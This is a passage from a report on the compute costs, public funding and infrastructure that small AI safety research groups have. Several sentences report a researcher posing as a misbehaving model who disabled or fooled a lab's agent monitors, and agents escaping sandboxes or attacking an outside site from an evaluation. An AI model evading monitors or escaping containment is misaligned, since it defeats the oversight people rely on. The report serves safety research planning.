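Labs could vet researchers and give approved ones a less restricted version of a model, much as OpenAI does for its selected Astra testers. The vetting would have to be quick and cheap to help small groups. An established evaluator can spend weeks negotiating terms, but two people with a three-month grant may have to choose a different experiment if access takes that long.

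## Compute and infrastructure for experiments

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but experimenting on it requires GPUs and a way to keep them working. A short calculation shows whether an experiment is held up mainly by coding or by hardware.

### What a training run costs

The standard estimate of the arithmetic in a training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes the text and another four when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters. An H100 can in theory perform almost 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so the estimates here assume 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful ones.

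Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens then takes 4.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, or about 3.3 hours on one GPU. On 10 October 2026, the software company IntuitionLabs found that the cloud providers Lambda and Runpod were both charging $3.99 an hour for an H100. At that price, the run costs about $13.

| Training run | GPU-hours | Cost at $3.99 an hour | Time on four GPUs |
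|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens | 3.3 | $13 | 50 minutes |
| Fine-tune 70 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens | 292 | $1,160 | 3 days |
| Train 8 billion parameters from scratch on 160 billion tokens | 5,300 | $21,000 | 8 weeks |
| Frontier-scale run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 347 million | $1.4 billion | 9,900 years |

Amazon charged $5.97 for H100s that customers book and pay for in advance, which would raise every cost in the table by half.

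These costs matter only relative to the cost of labour. At Anthropic's rate of $150 an hour, a week of one person's work costs as much as 1,500 GPU-hours. If an experiment takes a week to code and 3.3 GPU-hours to run, nearly all of its cost is labour, and a coding agent makes it far cheaper. If the agent cuts the coding to a day, labour costs $1,200, about as much as a single run on the 70-billion-parameter model. GPUs then become the larger expense after 300 GPU-hours instead of 1,500.

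Most projects need more than one run. A 1,024-run sweep like the one in the discussion of Braun's work would use about 3,400 GPU-hours and cost $13,600 on the 8-billion-parameter model. On the 70-billion-parameter model, it would use about 299,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.2 million. An agent could write the code for either sweep in an afternoon, but most small groups could afford only the $13,600 one.

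Greenblatt's rule for trading labour against compute is a reasonable approximation for a team choosing between a few more runs and a little more thought, but it fails for a team that can't afford the smallest experiment that would answer its question.

### What the formula leaves out

The hidden-behaviour experiment gives a rough check on the formula. Each model trained on about 7,200 examples. If an example averages 500 tokens (an assumption), one pass through the data should take an H100 about seven minutes by the formula. Kane and colleagues reported roughly two hours. They may have made several passes, and small jobs often leave much of a GPU idle. Even so, a group that budgeted by the formula alone could underestimate the GPU time it needs by a factor of ten.

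The formula also leaves out memory. Training every parameter in the standard way takes about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights, gradients and optimizer state. For 70 billion parameters that comes to 1.1 terabytes, the memory of 14 H100s. A group therefore has to rent at least two eight-GPU machines, rather than one GPU for 292 hours, and split the training across them. This is the kind of distributed-systems work that small groups struggled to hire for. LoRA avoids most of it because it trains only a small set of added parameters.

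Many safety experiments also have the model write a lot of text, either to test it or to reward good answers during training. Writing a token should take a third as many operations as training on one, but it can cost more. Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines, fine-tunes models on the company's own hardware. In November 2026, the company's *Models & Pricing* listed $0.60 per million tokens for generating text with Qwen3-8B and $0.44 for training it.

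Papers can also leave out some of the runs behind their results. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the GPU counts stated in 140 papers with the counts their first authors reported when asked. The first authors reported more GPUs than the paper stated in 46% of cases and fewer in 15%. Some respondents said they had left experiments out or had reported only their main set-up.

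GPU rental prices are also rising, partly because of demand for coding agents. So although these agents make code cheaper for small groups, they have made experiments somewhat more expensive to run. In early 2026, *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that H100 rental prices had risen by 40%. It attributed the increase to a run on GPUs, driven partly by demand for Claude Code. IntuitionLabs found further increases later in the year, with Runpod's price rising from $3.29 to $3.99 between August and October.

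### How much compute outsiders have

In a 2024 survey, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still cited those figures in November. Hao and colleagues looked at papers on large general-purpose models accepted at leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and also found a median of four GPUs. The median project in their survey lasted 123 days.

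Four GPUs running continuously for 123 days provide about 11,800 GPU-hours. That would cover 3,500 of the smaller fine-tuning runs in the table or 40 of the larger ones, and the hidden-behaviour project would have used less than 5% of it. The usable amount is lower in practice because GPUs are shared through queues. Even so, a median academic team probably had the hardware for many more small experiments than its people could build, so agents remove the main limit on this kind of work.

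Computing resources vary widely among research institutions. According to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025), four institutions hold about 74% of the GPU capacity at the country's research institutions. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found computing clusters at 55 of 64 universities but at only eight of 38 universities of applied sciences. Access rules also differ among the 87 German clusters. Ten serve only particular research groups, while nine require only a simple request.

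American universities have much less computing capacity than industry, and *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) suggests that they are falling further behind. University systems were growing by about 18% a year and industrial ones by 78%. If those rates continued, the ratio of industrial to university capacity would grow by about half every year, however much coding agents reduced the work of writing code. These figures don't necessarily mean that the gap in safety research is widening, because they cover all scientific computing and a lab's safety team gets only part of its company's added capacity.

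Some evidence suggests that GPUs matter less than one might fear. In an older survey of more than 400 AI researchers by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, more respondents named talent than compute as the main limit on their choice of projects. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) analysed 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. A small share of papers reported most of the GPU capacity, but citations and awards were spread much more evenly. Total capacity did little to explain which papers became influential.

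Both findings, like the 521-work dataset on frontier access, leave out studies that people never proposed because they lacked the resources. The CSET survey also predates coding agents. If talent was the tighter limit partly because projects needed skilled programmers, easier coding should make compute the limit more often.

### Applying for more

Researchers who need more computing power than their institution provides can apply for time on a public system. In the UK, the research funder UKRI manages access to the Isambard-AI supercomputer, and its *AI open access call* (2026) offered 8 million GPU-hours. The US has the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which combines federal supercomputers with cloud credits from companies. NAIRR allocates resources monthly, according to *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) by the grant-search website Granted.

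Individual institutions also offer compute. Harvard University gives its faculty time on the cluster of its Kempner Institute, which studies intelligence. Thinking Machines offers credits for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*), and Anthropic provides compute to its fellows.

| Source of compute | Size per project | Equivalent H100-hours at $3.99 | Timing |
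|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI open call (UKRI) | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | Much the same | Earliest start 38 days after the deadline |
| NAIRR (Granted) | About $30,000 to $500,000 | 7,500 to 125,000 | Monthly allocations |
| Kempner awards (Harvard University) | Up to 64 GPUs for up to 30 days | Up to 46,000 | Most start within 90 days of the award notice |
| Safety grants (Thinking Machines) | Up to $50,000 in credits | 12,500 | Review within a week of the deadline, then up to six months' use |
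| Anthropic fellowship (Granted) | About $60,000 | 15,000 | Four-month placement |

The British call shows how a generous scheme can miss small groups. Its minimum request of 50,000 GPU-hours was 92 times what the hidden-behaviour project used. Leaders of academic projects had to be employees at lecturer level or above, which ruled out most doctoral students and postdocs. AI safety was not among the priority areas, though a safety project might have fitted under "AI for scientific discovery", which included new algorithms and software tools. Every applicant had to review up to five competing proposals. Even the call's entire 8 million GPU-hours would cover only about 2% of the frontier run in the table.

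The safety grants from Thinking Machines are a much better match. At $0.44 per million tokens, $50,000 would pay for more than 1,100 fine-tuning runs of 100 million tokens on Qwen3-8B. But the company set a single deadline, 25 September, so a group that had its idea in October could not apply. Europe's public supercomputing body, EuroHPC, gives start-ups, small companies and other entry-level users access within two working days, according to Granted.

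Public funders also give cash grants for safety research. The UK's AI Security Institute awards up to £200,000 per project through its Challenge Fund. Granted's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom* reports that the institute's Alignment Project is spending £27 million on 60 projects, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million and optional access to compute. OpenAI, which helps fund the Alignment Project, says that research requiring frontier models and a lot of compute is "often difficult for independent researchers to explore" and describes labs as uniquely placed to do it. OpenAI has an interest in that view, but the costs in the first table support it.

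American academics face some uncertainty about future access to shared computing. NAIRR's pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, and NSF, the US science funder, is turning successful parts of it into a permanent service. ACCESS, the older programme that allocates time on national research computers, has funding only until 2027. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the computing time on these national systems from 2014 to 2023, so shared computing has tended to go to people who already had more resources.

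Waiting for GPUs also delays projects more than it used to. When a team needed two months to write its software, it could apply for GPUs and build while it waited. If an agent finishes the software in three days, a wait of five weeks or three months becomes the longest part of the project. A group with a few thousand dollars can avoid the wait by renting GPUs at a cloud company's posted price, so small unrestricted grants may now help it more than large allocations of free compute.

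### Whether copying can make up for less compute

A group with few GPUs can also use methods that others needed many GPUs to discover. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how far this helps AI companies with about a tenth of the compute of frontier labs. A method narrows the gap only if it helps the company with less compute more, because one that makes both companies twice as efficient leaves the gap at tenfold.

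Other groups have copied leading labs' work quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors produced their own reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

Epoch still doubts that copying can offset a tenfold gap. A company that learns how a method works has to run its own training, and the leaders advance in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with relatively little compute, still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need for extensive experiments. The leaders can also copy from the companies behind them, particularly from open models. Epoch is more hopeful about training on the outputs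 of a stronger model, which might make a company several times as efficient, but guesses that the gain is less than tenfold. It acknowledges that the evidence is limited.

The argument is about companies racing to build the best model, which safety groups usually aren't doing. If a lab publishes a way to detect hidden behaviour, a small group that repeats it on an 8-billion-parameter model gains something useful even if the lab has already moved on. With coding agents, repeating published work takes much less work. METR reports that agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks. But MirrorCode, the benchmark behind this claim, covers ordinary software, where the original program shows what the copy should do, and a research paper gives an agent less to check against.

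Epoch's test works better for the relative gap. Labs can also use agents to reimplement the outside research they read, so easier copying helps them too. Outsiders gain more when researchers at a lab release trained models along with their method, as they did with *AuditBench*, because outsiders then don't need the compute to train those models.

### Infrastructure beyond the code

Suppose a group has funding for 32 GPUs and a script that trains one model. It wants to train 200 models and test each as an agent that can run commands. The GPUs are probably spread across four machines, which need a fast connection and shared storage to work as a cluster. The group also needs a job scheduler to divide the GPUs among the runs. It needs monitoring to detect when a run has stopped learning, or when a run has finished on a Friday night and left eight rented GPUs idle, which costs about $1,500 over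 a weekend.

The tests need sandboxes, isolated environments where a model can run commands without reaching the group's files or the internet. All of this needs maintenance, because disks fill up, passwords expire and new library versions break working scripts. Someone has to be responsible for the system every week, even if an agent can write the scheduler.

Small groups can get much of this infrastructure for free or cheaply. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, provides standard parts for building evaluations, including scoring, logs and sandboxes. Petri, which Anthropic released openly, lets a researcher describe a situation in plain language. One model then acts out the situation with the model under study, and another scores the conversation. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running very large numbers of evaluations in the cloud, and at least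 one government unit uses it.

Researchers can also get access to model internals through a shared service. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic project, hosts large open-weight models and accepts code written with the NNsight library. A researcher with a laptop can send it an experiment that reads or changes a model's activations and get back the results without loading the model locally.

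Managed fine-tuning replaces still more engineering. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Tinker chooses the hardware for each job and recovers from errors automatically. Training Qwen3-8B on 100 million tokens costs $44 on Tinker, compared with about $13 for the bare GPU time, so the researcher pays roughly $30 to avoid running a cluster. The service is even more useful for big models such as the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and wouldn't fit on any machine a small group is likely to rent. Training it on 100 million tokens costs $3,200 on Tinker.

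Tinker is convenient, but it offers only LoRA, and the company decides which models to keep. In June 2026 it retired all its Llama models, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions. A group in the middle of a study on one of them would have had to set up its own training or start again with another model.

Outsiders can't use a lab's production training system or internal clusters, and they can study the software that labs use to monitor their own agents only if a lab lets them in. A METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for a few weeks posed as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR concluded that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. An outside group could build a toy version of such monitors with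 an agent's help, but it would learn little about whether the real ones work.

### Whether agents can replace infrastructure

METR found that agents can complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify. Much infrastructure code is easy to verify. For example, a group can test a job queue by submitting a hundred small jobs, killing a few and checking that all of them finish. Agents can also do some of the daily work of running the infrastructure. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an agent worked out why its rented machines kept crashing. But OpenAI's agents usually failed when they tried to launch training runs on their own.

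Sandboxes are harder to verify, because a sandbox can pass every ordinary test and still have a hole that a model trying to escape can find. METR's list of recent incidents includes agents breaking out of sandboxes, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an evaluation that was supposed to contain them. A group that studies dangerous behaviour would be safer with a widely used sandbox, whose weaknesses other people have had time to find and fix, than with one an agent has just built.

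Agents also need infrastructure of their own, because their training data contain few examples of the specialised libraries that safety researchers use. In 2025, a project in SPAR, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, found that agents consistently struggled with one such library, NNsight, even when given working examples. Several safety libraries had no reference documentation, or had it in a form the coding tool couldn't index.

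The project proposed several fixes, most of which take between a week and three months. The simplest is to combine a library's code into one file that an agent can read at once, leaving out parts that use up space, such as long change histories. Another is to generate searchable documentation automatically. The most interesting is a guide built from an agent's own mistakes. The agent tries realistic tasks with the library, notes what it misunderstood and how it solved the problem, and tries alternative methods. A fresh agent then attempts tasks with only the guide, to test whether it helps.

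The ready-made set-ups described near the start, in which an agent may edit only certain files, came from the same project. It also called for benchmarks of how well agents use safety tools, with tasks ranging from printing the dimensions of one layer's output to replicating a whole paper. Without these benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether the other fixes work. The project produced pilot versions of some of its ideas but didn't measure how much they improved results. It also used Claude 3.7, so agents in late 2026 may need less help.

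These proposals would still suit small groups well, because one person's guide to a library helps everyone who uses it. The project also expected the proposals to speed up safety research more than other AI research, since agents already handle mainstream libraries. Labs that use the same public tools would benefit too, but their staff can already ask colleagues how a tool works.

METR's hiring is a sign that agents haven't made infrastructure staff unnecessary. Between March and June 2026, it moved some of its best infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs. METR had free tokens from several labs and, judging by the transcript study, its staff saved a lot of time with Claude Code. It would therefore have been among the first organisations to notice if agents could run an evaluation platform with little human help. Infrastructure staff are also expensive, since an outside group must compete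 for them with labs where even junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year, by Epoch's estimate.

This is only one case, and the contractors were already doing the work, so the change may reflect METR's new donations more than a growing need for engineers. Agents might make a good infrastructure engineer more valuable by letting one person look after a much larger system. METR also runs evaluations on a scale that few small groups attempt. Two researchers who rent eight GPUs for a month can probably get by with an agent and a managed service. If they later need to run thousands of evaluations at once, they can start from Hawk, but one of them will have to keep it running.
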